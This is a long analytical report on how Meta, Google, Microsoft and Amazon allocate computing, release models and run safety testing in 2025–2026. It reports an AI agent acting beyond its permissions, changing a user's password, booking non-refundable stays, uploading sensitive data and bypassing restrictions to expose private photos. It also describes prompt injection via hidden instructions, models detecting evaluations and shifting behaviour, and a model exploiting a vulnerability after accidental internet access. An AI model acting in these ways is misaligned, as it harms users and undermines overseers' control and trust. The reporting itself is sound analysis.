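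Muse's returns are much harder to estimate. The Daily Upside's *Meta's Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result* reports that Benjamin Black, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, put its 2030 revenue between $2.4 billion and $36 billion. Citi's analysts thought $27 billion was possible. Bank of America's analysts expected Muse to use up capacity without bringing in revenue through at least next year. If Meta allocated chips only by provable returns, Muse would get very few, so Meta must also be counting on distant returns or following Zuckerberg's preferences.

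Meta told investors that it would use its computing capacity for training, its core business and new products, but it didn't say how much would go to each, so its outlook doesn't show how it chooses among them. Because the list doesn't include cloud customers, Meta can move chips between uses without breaking a promise to a customer who rents them.

Microsoft does have such tenants, and in January 2026 its finance chief, Amy Hood, described how they compete with its own products for chips. Azure had grown 39% in the latest quarter, and Hood told analysts that growth would have exceeded 40% if Microsoft had given Azure all the graphics chips it had brought into service over the previous two quarters. Microsoft instead supplied its own Copilot products first, then research and development, and gave Azure the rest.

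Her remark is good evidence that Microsoft gave up some cloud revenue for the sake of its own products, though it also suited her to present Azure's growth rate as the result of a choice when investors were worried about demand. It does not show that Microsoft puts free assistants ahead of cloud customers. The products she named, Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, earn most of their money from subscriptions, and Microsoft can sell them to companies that already pay for its software.

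Training is the hardest use of computing to value because it earns nothing until a model is ready, yet a company that neglects it may have nothing worth serving a year later. Dwarkesh argues that AI laboratories would prefer not to use a growing share of their computing to answer users, since they see today's models as a way to fund better ones. He cites an Epoch estimate that OpenAI spent about a quarter of its 2024 computing budget on serving users, and guesses that the share is now around half or higher.

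### Zuckerberg's promise about computing power

On 15 September 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had committed "the significant majority of compute towards serving people" and would not race towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves with little human direction. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces the post. He was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown, according to Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Zuckerberg presented the commitment as one each laboratory could make by itself, and said Meta had already delayed Muse for several months for safety and security.

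The idea comes from his 10 August Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which contained a weaker version. He wrote that Meta, other frontier laboratories and sympathetic cloud companies must together build enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improvement while giving most of it to people's own goals. Because this target applies to the companies as a group, one of them could devote a large share of its computing power to self-improvement if the others devoted less.

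PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that the essay neither defines "significant majority" nor explains how anybody would verify it. The definition makes a great deal of difference. Suppose Meta divided its chips like this, with invented figures:

- 35% to ranking posts and advertisements
- 20% to assistants
- 30% to ordinary training, under the direction of its researchers
- 15% to AI systems that work on improving AI

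The share of computing that serves people is 20% if only assistants count, 55% if ranking posts and ads also counts, and 85% if everything except self-improvement counts. Meta could truthfully claim to have kept its promise under the broadest definition, but it would clearly have broken it under the strictest. An advertising company can reach a majority unusually easily because showing people posts and ads already takes a lot of computing.

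A fixed share also doesn't limit the total computing power used for self-improvement. If Meta's capacity grew fivefold and it kept 15% for self-improvement, it would use five times as much computing power for that purpose. More seriously, Zuckerberg warns in the essay that a self-improving system might theoretically get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. If a system running on 10% of the chips became 100 times as efficient while the other 90% stayed as they were, it would have about 92% of the effective computing power. Meta could share the improvement with its other systems, but a promise about chips does not oblige it to do so.

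An auditor could still check the promise if Meta settled the definitions and opened its records. Data centres log which jobs run on which chips and for how long, so an auditor could add up chip-hours by purpose and inspect a sample of jobs to check that Meta had labelled them correctly. The hardest cases would be AI agents that write code for Meta's own researchers. Technically these agents are answering requests, as Muse does, but their work may go into the next model. The count would also have to include capacity Meta rents from other companies.

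Without access to the records, outsiders can estimate a data centre's size from its power supply and equipment, but they can't tell what its chips are doing. Meta's October outlook, published five weeks after Zuckerberg made the promise, gave investors no breakdown they could use to test it. As a first step, Meta could publish the share of its computing used for each purpose every year, in fixed categories. Until it does, the commitment is weak evidence of restraint, because a company that wants billions of people to use its assistant would probably use most of its computing to serve them anyway.

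### Why Meta gave Llama away

Meta released its Llama models with open weights from 2023 onwards, and Zuckerberg defended the policy in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* collects several of his safety arguments. He thought open models should be safer because more people could examine them. He wanted people to judge a model's danger by how much it adds to what anyone could find with a search engine. He also argued that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check.

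He also gave commercial reasons, making this one of the few release decisions for which a platform company has openly stated its financial motive. Meta had resented depending on Apple's rules for phone apps and did not want to depend on a rival's AI model too. Meta also did not sell access to models, so giving Llama away would not undercut its revenue as it would for a company that did.

Complements are products that people use together, so when the price of one falls, demand for the other tends to rise. In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky explained that a company can therefore profit by making its product's complements cheap. Cheap AI complements Meta's products because it helps people produce more posts and videos for Facebook and Instagram, and helps small businesses make more ads. It also lowers the prices that OpenAI and Google can charge, which leaves them less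 money for services that compete with Meta's for people's attention.

Meta would have needed its own model whether or not it published one. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* describes running another developer's model as uneconomic for a company of Meta's size. Once Meta had paid to train Llama for its own apps, publishing it cost little more.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company could earn $1 billion a year by selling access to a closed model. If it published the model, it would lose that income, because other firms could host the same model and undercut its price. But it would earn $0.8 billion in extra advertising and save $0.5 billion from other people's improvements, so it would gain $0.3 billion overall. If access could earn $3 billion, publishing would bring the same benefits but leave the company $1.7 billion worse off.

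### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

Meta began to qualify its support for open source in July 2025. Zuckerberg opened his letter *Personal Superintelligence* by claiming that the company had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves. He added that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source (Fortune, 2025). A year earlier, he had called open source necessary for a positive future.

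In April 2026 Meta announced Muse Spark as a closed model, according to AFP's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). On 9 July Meta opened an updated version, Muse Spark 1.1, to outside developers through its own interface and published a safety report covering chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta was now selling access to its models, so the commercial argument of 2024 no longer fully applied.

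On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights, and Zuckerberg promised more open models. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics chip, according to Sunnetci (2026), *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power*. Meta also planned an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced coding model at the time, according to CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence*. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that by October developers could run Muse Spark Open on Apple's Mac Studio, a desktop computer, without a cloud service.

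Meta may have kept Spark closed for safety reasons. Zuckerberg announced the more careful policy nine months before Spark appeared, so he didn't invent it to justify that launch. There is also reason to test a model in closed form first, because a company cannot recall open weights after a problem emerges and users can strip out the safeguards. But if Spark was too dangerous to publish in April, Meta would need to explain why it could plan to publish a later version in August. The safety tests might have reassured the company. Rival open models might also have become so capable that, by Zuckerberg's 2024 reasoning, another one would add little danger.

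A commercial head start explains the same sequence. In the August essay, Zuckerberg called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" because people always want the most advanced models, or the best at a given cost. By that logic, Meta should keep a new model to itself while the model is ahead and publish it once competitors catch up. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) notes that in April, the month Spark came out, Axios had reported Meta's plan to resume open releases. That suggests Meta intended from the start to keep the closed period temporary, but it does not show whether Meta wanted the time for testing, sales or both.

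Quality may have mattered too. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and AFP reports that cheap open models from China had pushed American companies to cut their prices. A model that is neither the best nor the cheapest is hard to sell, so the company loses little by giving it away. But Ara Kharazian, the chief economist of Ramp, which tracks business spending, told Big Technology that OpenAI and Anthropic were losing ground to other American models, not to Chinese or open ones. Ramp found that frontier models' share of AI spending fell from 53% at the start of August to 45% a month later.

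Serving cost is another reason to release a small model like Glimmer. People who run it on their own computers supply the chip and the electricity, so Meta pays nothing for their use. Meta also gets no fees or conversation data from them, so such a release suits a company short of chips much better than one that mainly wants more data.

In arguing for wide release, Zuckerberg says that a laboratory that trains powerful models and keeps them for itself is more dangerous than one that shares them, and that wide access to AI with cybersecurity skills lets more people find and repair weaknesses. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune that Meta had chosen a path of "human replacement and disempowerment", and called on governments to bring about a pause. The two disagree about whether more copies of a capable system make people safer, and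 the answer probably depends on the skill in question. A bank can patch a software flaw once someone finds it, but no one can quickly protect a whole population against a new disease. Zuckerberg acknowledges that biological risk needs more humility, and proposes controls on dangerous materials and faster development of cures.

Meta is moving further into selling AI with Muse Wonder. Zuckerberg listed it among the achievements of the summer quarter, but Ekonomist's *Gelirleri yüzde 26 arttı, hisseleri coştu* (2026) dates its release to 19 October, the Monday before the October results. Meta designed it for complex coding, legal and financial questions, according to Asianet Newsable. Businesses already pay OpenAI and Anthropic for help with these subjects. Meta has also launched Muse Code, an agent that competes with the two companies' coding tools.

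So far these sales can only be small. Meta's apps division took in $1.10 billion of non-advertising revenue in the quarter, including older sources such as fees for business messages on WhatsApp. That was up 59% from a year earlier but was less than 2% of Meta's revenue. The decision to sell Wonder makes more sense as a bet on later income, or as a way to reassure investors that the AI laboratory can earn something, than as a response to money already coming in.

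Muse is still mostly free. wallstreet-online's *Meta liefert starke Zahlen* (2026) lists advertising, subscriptions and shopping as possible future sources of income. In the August essay, Zuckerberg promised free versions for billions of people and a "dynamic auction mechanism" for anyone who wants to pay for more computing power. He said the auction would guarantee the lowest possible price and direct capacity to the uses that people collectively find most valuable. PPC Land notes that he gave no parameters for it.

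The plan does not specify how much capacity Meta would reserve for free users. Suppose Meta has 100 units, reserves 60 for free users and auctions the other 40 to paying users. If paying demand doubles the price, Meta gives up twice as much income on the 60 free units. Managers would then be tempted to shrink the reserve, give free users a cheaper model, or slow their answers. An auction also measures value by willingness to pay, so a rich person seeking a minor convenience can outbid a poor person with an urgent need. The free tier is the only part of the plan that corrects for this, so its size and quality matter more than the auction's rules.

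### Google's cheap models and restricted flagships

Google faces a tighter limit than Meta on what it can spend to run a model, because it earns its money search by search, at just under 4 cents each in 2024. Reading 5,000 tokens of web pages and writing a 500-token answer would cost about 0.8 cents at Muse Spark's list price and 7.5 cents at Astra's. Google makes its own chips and its costs are certainly different, but no search company could use a model as expensive as Astra for every query and pay for it with ads.

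Unsurprisingly, Google's cheaper Flash models kept advancing in 2026, reaching version 3.8 by 2 September. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, the more powerful model in the same generation, according to United Daily News' *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026). This was probably the flagship whose delay in July led people to ask whether Google was falling behind.

Google more likely ended Pro because its quality disappointed than because it cost too much to serve, though serving cost may help explain the attention to Flash. Google could have covered Pro's cost by keeping it out of free search and charging developers and subscribers enough. But a model that cost more than Flash without being clearly better than its rivals would have attracted few buyers, and launching it would have confirmed the doubts about Google. Google could also make better use of the chips by serving waiting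 cloud customers and preparing another generation of models. No public evidence points to a failed safety test, though Google would have had reasons not to publicise one.

Google announced its next flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and initially restricted access to it. It has also reserved first access to Gemini 4 Carbon, its cybersecurity model, for selected defenders. Both launches let Google show investors and customers a frontier model before having to serve it to everyone.

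How a company chooses its first users helps to distinguish between its possible motives. Google picked Carbon's first users by what they do. If a shortage of chips were the only problem, Google could raise the price until demand matched supply, and the first users would be whoever paid most. Choosing users by their work fits a safety motive much better, because defenders can use the model to repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. It also protects Google from the blame and possible legal claims that would follow if its model helped someone break into a hospital.

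Google's reason for restricting Argon is less clear. A restricted start can help a company find dangerous behaviour, ration chips, fix faults before the public sees them and make a product seem exclusive. Outsiders will learn more from how Google widens access. If it does so as new data centres open, capacity was probably the main limit. If it publishes test results or new safeguards before adding users, safety is the better explanation.

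### Microsoft and Amazon as resellers

Microsoft and Amazon have less at stake in any one model. They develop their own, called MAI and Nova respectively, but they also sell many other developers' models through their clouds. Their decision is usually whether to add another developer's model to a catalogue, after that developer has decided to build it and done most of the testing.

Cloud companies tend to add models quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap open-weight model that did well at reasoning, on 20 January 2025. Microsoft and Amazon both offered it within about ten days, although Microsoft was then OpenAI's largest backer and Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic. Cheaper AI increases demand for the computing that cloud companies sell, so they profit from cheap models for much the same reason as Meta did with Llama.

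A cloud company would still earn more per customer by selling its own model. Suppose a customer pays $100 for AI and the computing costs $40. If another developer owns the model and takes $40, the cloud company keeps $20. If the cloud company owns the model, it keeps $60 before development costs. On that basis, its own model earns more in total if it attracts more than a third as many customers. Where customers strongly prefer Claude or GPT, the cloud company does better by selling those models. Customers' judgment of quality is therefore the main influence on which models it offers, and Microsoft and Amazon have little reason to rush out a weak flagship.

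A company that offers many models can also delay a risky one more easily. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, days after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X. Tom Warren of *The Verge* reported the following month that, because of that episode, Microsoft was bringing Grok 4 to Azure slowly and testing it with a small group of customers. Microsoft did not offer it generally until late September. It lost little by waiting because its customers had plenty of other models to choose from, whereas xAI would have had no comparable model to sell if it had waited.

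However, the reseller has less incentive to look for problems, because much of the blame for a model's misbehavior goes to its developer and the cloud company can switch to another model. Grok's failure had been public and embarrassing, so Microsoft did not need to discover it. A hidden fault, such as a tendency to help with cyberattacks, might not have slowed the listing unless Microsoft had tested for it.

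Google falls between these companies and Meta. It has its own flagship model, but its cloud division also sells Anthropic's models, so it can restrict Argon for a few months and still offer business customers a frontier model. Meta has no such substitute to offer while it delays its own model.

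## How launch schedules affect safety testing and staffing

A company such as Meta, which has no substitute to sell during a delay, has a strong reason to keep its launch date even if training overruns. Much of the safety testing comes near the end, so shortening it is an obvious way to make up lost time.

### From finished training to launch

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes these final steps for Muse Spark, the model Meta launched on 8 April 2026. According to the report, staff measured what the model could do before they added safeguards, partly by testing a version that had received no safety training. They looked for skills that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and for signs that people could lose control of the model. They could not rule out that it would substantially help a chemical or biological attacker,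 so they rated it "high risk" in that area.

Meta then added safeguards, such as refusals and monitoring for persistent misuse, and tested whether people could get round them. An outside team found a handful of ways to do so, and Meta fixed most of them before launch. Apollo Research, another outside group, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also examined Muse Spark. In the final ratings, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and its director of alignment and risk put the remaining risk at "moderate or lower".

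A fixed launch date can shorten every step:

| Step | What it should establish | What a deadline can cut |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | What the model could help someone do without safeguards | Attempts to get the model's best performance |
| Misuse tests | Whether people can get round the safeguards | Repairs, and new tests after the repairs |
| Outside evaluation | What the company's own staff missed | Testers' time and access |
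| Sign-off | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The chance to ask for more evidence |
| Published report | What outsiders can check | Detail, or publication before launch |

Hurried capability tests are particularly risky because their results can look reassuring. A low score may mean that the model is harmless or that the testers did not try hard enough. Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo found that Muse Spark did so more often than any model it had previously examined. Meta's follow-up found that this awareness had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. A team three days from launch might well have skipped that follow-up.

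Shorter testing also makes rare faults easier to miss. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in every 1,000 tasks. Testers who run 500 tasks have about a 39% chance of seeing it happen, and they need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance. If 1.8 million people each give the released agent one task a day, the harmful behavior will occur about 1,800 times a day.

OpenAI's launches in 2024 and 2025, when ChatGPT carried no ads, provide direct evidence that deadlines shorten testing. Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski of the *Washington Post* reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024) that the company squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch was stressful for its staff. Cristina Criddle of the *Financial Times* reported in *OpenAI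 slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for newer models. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

### Which product Meta delayed

Meta delayed the launch of Muse by several months for extra testing and security reviews, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On 15 September 2026 Zuckerberg cited the delay as an example of a company voluntarily slowing down for safety, and argued that legal liability and users' trust give every developer reason to be careful.

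Meta delayed the Muse agent, which ETV Bharat wrongly calls an AI model, but kept releasing the models behind it. Muse Spark came out in April and version 1.1 in July. Version 1.3 followed on 2 September, six days before the agent, and Wang told Axios that its improvements would help with products such as personal agents (Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026)). Zuckerberg was answering a proposal to slow the development of frontier models. The Muse delay is a poor precedent for that proposal because Meta postponed an app while it went on training more capable models.

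Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters that the company had put off Muse's release in April to make the agent more secure, according to NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*. The delay lasted about five months. Employees testing earlier versions had found that Muse sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites, according to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*.

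Meta's own measurements from April also gave it good reason to wait. An agent that reads email and websites may meet text written to hijack it, such as a hidden instruction to forward the user's messages to a stranger. Researchers call this prompt injection. Muse Spark was more vulnerable to it than its main rivals, and it did poorly on two other tests of agents:

| Test (lower is safer) | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
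|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful prompt injections (AgentDojo) | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Compliance with harmful multi-step requests (AgentHarm) | 26.0% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
| Harmful actions in staged scenarios (Agentic Misalignment) | 47.7% | 0% | 0% | 51.4% |

If each attack succeeded independently at the AgentDojo rate, at least one of ten attacks would succeed against an agent running on Muse Spark about 71% of the time, compared with about 2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Most web pages contain no such attack, but criminals will have a strong incentive to plant them once millions of people let agents spend money.

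Meta described its agent tests as a baseline for future products because the version of Meta AI that Muse Spark then powered had no connected email or payment tools for attackers to exploit, but Muse connects to both.

During the delay, Meta worked on protections around the model. The best known is Sentinel, a separate system that controls Muse's access to the internet and connected services. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta executives told Axios that users start approving requests by reflex when they receive too many, so Muse asks only about the more sensitive actions. Meta also stores passwords and payment details so that Muse can use them without seeing them. The encrypted version, which would prevent Meta from accessing people's data, was not ready at launch.

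### Why the delay ended, and what followed

In August Zuckerberg met Wang and Nat Friedman, the head of AI products, to discuss Instinct, a 14-person start-up whose agent was becoming popular. Zuckerberg feared losing Meta's competitive edge and declared Muse ready despite the risks, according to three people with knowledge of the meeting cited in an article carried by The Indian Express. Two of them said Wang and Friedman knew of safety problems in recent tests, including one in which Muse changed a user's password without permission. A Meta spokesman disputed that pressure from Instinct caused the launch and pointed to the months of delay.

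The two accounts are compatible. Meta may have waited for good reasons while no rival had a popular consumer agent, then decided that the disadvantages of waiting had become too great. Google similarly held back before ChatGPT's release and moved faster afterward. Shah told Reuters that the extra work had allowed Muse to "cross the threshold" of Meta's minimum requirements for safety, security, privacy and performance. To settle the matter, an outsider would need to know what those requirements were in April, whether Meta changed them in August, and how Muse scored in both months.

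There is little evidence of outside checks on Muse. Meta's launch announcement named no independent tester, and Zuckerberg made only a general statement that Meta's AI laboratory works with independent experts and critics. The documented outside tests were of Meta's models. Apollo examined Muse Spark in the spring. Another testing company, Irregular, accidentally gave a Meta model access to the internet, and the model exploited a security vulnerability. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026) in August.

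Employees were still finding faults in the week of the launch. In internal posts seen by Reuters, one employee praised Muse as "the third participant" on a honeymoon in Indonesia, but others reported that it had uploaded sensitive information without permission, stopped monitoring ticket sales without notice, and bypassed its restrictions to expose someone's private iCloud photos. Meta did not immediately comment on these incidents.

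*Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, in The Straits Times, reports that by November Reuters had reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions since the launch. One employee received two bank balances that were not his. Another reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, although Meta had promised the agent would check before making purchases. Meta called these isolated incidents and said many apparent leaks were hallucinations (information the model had made up), which it had already addressed. Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances belonged to real people.

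Many of the posts came from a group that exists to collect complaints, so they can't show how often Muse fails. Some of the failures may be so rare that even long testing would miss them. But Meta could have settled the question of Muse's access to private messages before launch with little delay. Working with staff from the messaging service Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, Reuters found that Muse could read Signal messages on an Android phone and an Apple laptop through permissions that users had granted during setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone. Meta says that Muse reaches other apps only with explicit permission, and the dispute is over how broadly to interpret that permission.

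### Automated reviews and safety staff

Meta's frontier safety framework covers only catastrophic risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Problems such as a changed password or an exposed photo fall under the ordinary risk review that every new product must pass, according to Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. In 2025 Meta planned to automate most of those reviews.

In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025), Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond of NPR described the plan using internal documents they had obtained. Under the old system, human reviewers had to approve a product change before launch. Under the new one, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision, with a list of risks and requirements. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. Meta aimed to automate up to 90% of its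 risk assessments and was considering doing so in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex ones. That could improve safety if it frees reviewers from trivial changes, but it is difficult to identify which changes are risky. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes, 50 of them dangerous, and sends 100 to human reviewers. If the questionnaire catches 80% of the dangerous changes, the reviewers see 40 and the other 10 go ahead without human review. The people answering the questionnaire also want to launch, and Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that past self-assessments had often become box-ticking exercises.

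According to Meta's description, an agent with access to people's email and money should have gone to human reviewers. It is harder to guess whether every later change to Muse also went to them, because Meta updates the product continuously.

Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025 and told staff that automation had reduced the need for manual reviews. In June 2026, during the Muse delay, it added specialists in agent security by hiring three of the founders of Virtue AI, which makes security tools for AI, and other members of their team, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Meta was reducing its total workforce at the time, and shed nearly 12,000 jobs in the year to September 2026. It has not said how many of those jobs involved AI safety or how many people work on it, so outsiders cannot tell whether its safety staff grew or shrank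 overall.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and late safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to subscribers and developers on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within a week. It published no safety report at the time. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told Maxwell Zeff of TechCrunch that the release was experimental (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). She said Google had already tested the model for safety, wanted feedback from limited use, and planned to publish the report when the model became generally available.

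Google published a short model card, a summary of the model's abilities and tests, on 16 April and a longer technical report later. Google's explanation is reasonable for a trial with a small group, but not for a model that anybody with a free account could use. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking transparency commitments it had made at an AI summit in Seoul the year before. According to *TIME*, Google gave the model to the UK's AI Security Institute only after the March release, so the institute's tests could not have influenced the decision to release it.

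A company that publishes its safety test results after launch may still have tested on time, but it has no publication deadline forcing it to finish its analysis by launch day. Outside experts also cannot spot gaps in the testing until the model is already in use.

Other developers have done the same, including some with little or no advertising:

| Model or product | Launch | Detailed safety report | Gap |
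|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | After the short model card of 16 April 2025 | More than 22 days |
| Amazon's Nova Premier | 30 April 2025 | July 2025 | More than two months |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
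| Meta's Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Dated 28 April 2026 | Up to 20 days |

These are prominent cases, not a random sample. Meta's entry is also uncertain. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) presented the report on launch day, so the later date may be that of a revision. Muse Spark 1.1 had also reached the high-risk threshold before safeguards, and its report is dated 9 July, the day the model was released (Meta, 2026).

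Google's safety reporting has improved. Around the launch of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published both a model card and a separate report under its safety framework. Embarrassment may have contributed, and so may a California law that, since January 2026, has required large developers to publish a transparency report by the time they launch a new frontier model.

### Who may stop a release

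Under Meta's framework, either the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk, who reports to him, can demand more tests or safeguards. Deployment also requires the chief AI officer's approval. Wang, who holds that post, leads the laboratory that builds the models, so he decides whether his own laboratory's models are safe enough to launch. He can halt a release without persuading anyone else, but he bears the blame if the laboratory falls behind.

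Google, Microsoft and Amazon published comparable rules in 2025. All four companies leave the decision to their own executives or internal committees, and each rule contains wording that could make it less demanding as rivals release more capable models.

| Company | Who may stop a release | How rivals' conduct could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Chief AI officer or director of alignment and risk | Part of the top risk level applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" an attack |
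| Google | Internal bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council | Google's adoption of its safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Microsoft | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Assessors count what the model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Senior leaders, after a report to the head of model development, the security chief and lawyers | The weapons threshold counts only help beyond what public tools already offer |

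Google discusses competition most openly, in the February 2025 version of its framework. It argues that some safeguards do society little good if other developers with equally dangerous models ignore them. Microsoft and Amazon base their tests on a related idea, that withholding a model prevents little additional harm if anyone can already download one that gives the same help.

Measuring each model against what is already available can let risk build up, because each release can raise the baseline. If every new model offers attackers 10% more help than the best existing one, the total help nearly doubles after seven releases, although no company has broken its rule. Meta partly avoids this problem by asking whether a catastrophe would be possible without general-purpose AI, a baseline that a rival's model does not raise. The "uniquely enable" wording is less clear, since a model is hardly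 unique if a competitor's can do the same.

Meta also bases its less formal standards, such as its internal limits for harmful content, partly on competing systems. For models at the highest risk level, it promises to protect the parameters from theft as far as is "commercially practicable". Microsoft made the firmest commitment of the four on paper, pledging to pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce.

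### Independent ratings

For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, eight outside experts assessed eight AI developers on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic scored 2.67 (C+), OpenAI 2.31 (C+), Google DeepMind 2.08 (C), xAI 1.17 (D) and Meta 1.10 (D). Three Chinese developers scored about the same as Meta or slightly lower.

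The grades are based mainly on what companies publish or tell the institute in a survey, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, and it chose both the indicators and the experts. Its scores for Meta predate the 2026 framework and the Muse Spark report, which would probably earn some credit. It did not grade Microsoft or Amazon.

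The companies' ranking depends on the method used. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how well companies manage risk, gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18% in July 2025. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* of December 2025, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored Google at 41 out of 100, Amazon at 39, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31. The index covers openness about training data and computing as well as safety, but it is useful because it includes Amazon, which depends much less on advertising than Google does and scored about the same.

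### Whether companies that live from advertising do worse

The institute's scores give the claim only limited support. Google and Meta average 1.59, compared with 2.49 for the two AI laboratories, but Google trails OpenAI by only 0.23 points and leads Meta by 0.98. SpaceX's xAI, which has very little advertising, scores almost the same as Meta. One plausible reason Google scores so far above Meta is Google DeepMind's long history of safety research.

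Model tests also give mixed results. The models from Meta and Google did worst on all three agent tests in the table above. But in the same report, Meta's Muse Spark refused dangerous chemical and biological requests more reliably than the other three models, and people trying to misuse it for cyberattacks succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.4. Meta chose and ran most of these tests, so the results in its favor deserve more suspicion than the rest.

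OpenAI and Anthropic have also loosened their safety commitments under competition. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection, provided that it said so publicly and kept its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

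OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Meta's delay, by contrast, affected only an app. But OpenAI and Anthropic paused after their own models had broken into other organisations' systems, so the pauses may reflect more dangerous models or more public embarrassment rather than greater caution.

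OpenAI cut testing short before it sold any ads, so a company doesn't need advertising revenue to do that or to weaken its promises. The comparison doesn't show whether advertising adds to the pressure at Google and Meta, because both also have controlling founders. The distinction between companies with and without advertising has also become less clear since OpenAI began selling ads in February 2026.

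Comparing products within one company would be more informative. If Google allowed less time to test new search page features than equally risky models for developers, the need to protect search income would be a more convincing explanation than competition between companies. In its framework, Meta promises to report how much time evaluators spent and how much access they had. If Meta published those figures for every release, they would show whether testing gets shorter when a rival launches first or when an earnings report is near.

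## When harm costs more than caution

Zuckerberg argued in his post of 15 September 2026 that AI companies will be careful without a coordinated slowdown, partly because people will not use agents that are misaligned with them and ignore what they ask. He expects trust and alignment to set models apart, so a laboratory that neglects them will fall behind. His other reason, in the text carried by ETV Bharat, is that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm.

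Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took much the same view that day. He told a conference that a company with an unsafe product should pause and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Amodei told the same conference that when one company has an accident, the others should examine their own records instead of attacking that company. His advice points to a weakness in Zuckerberg's first reason. Customers can punish a company for a faulty model by switching to a rival's, but they have no safer alternative if all the leading models share the fault.

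### When caution pays

A company that cares only about money will be careful when carelessness would cost it more than it earns:

p × L ÷ (1 + r)^t + C > G

- p is the added chance of a penalty from going ahead, and L is the size of the penalty.
- t is the number of years before the company pays, and r is the yearly rate at which it discounts future money.
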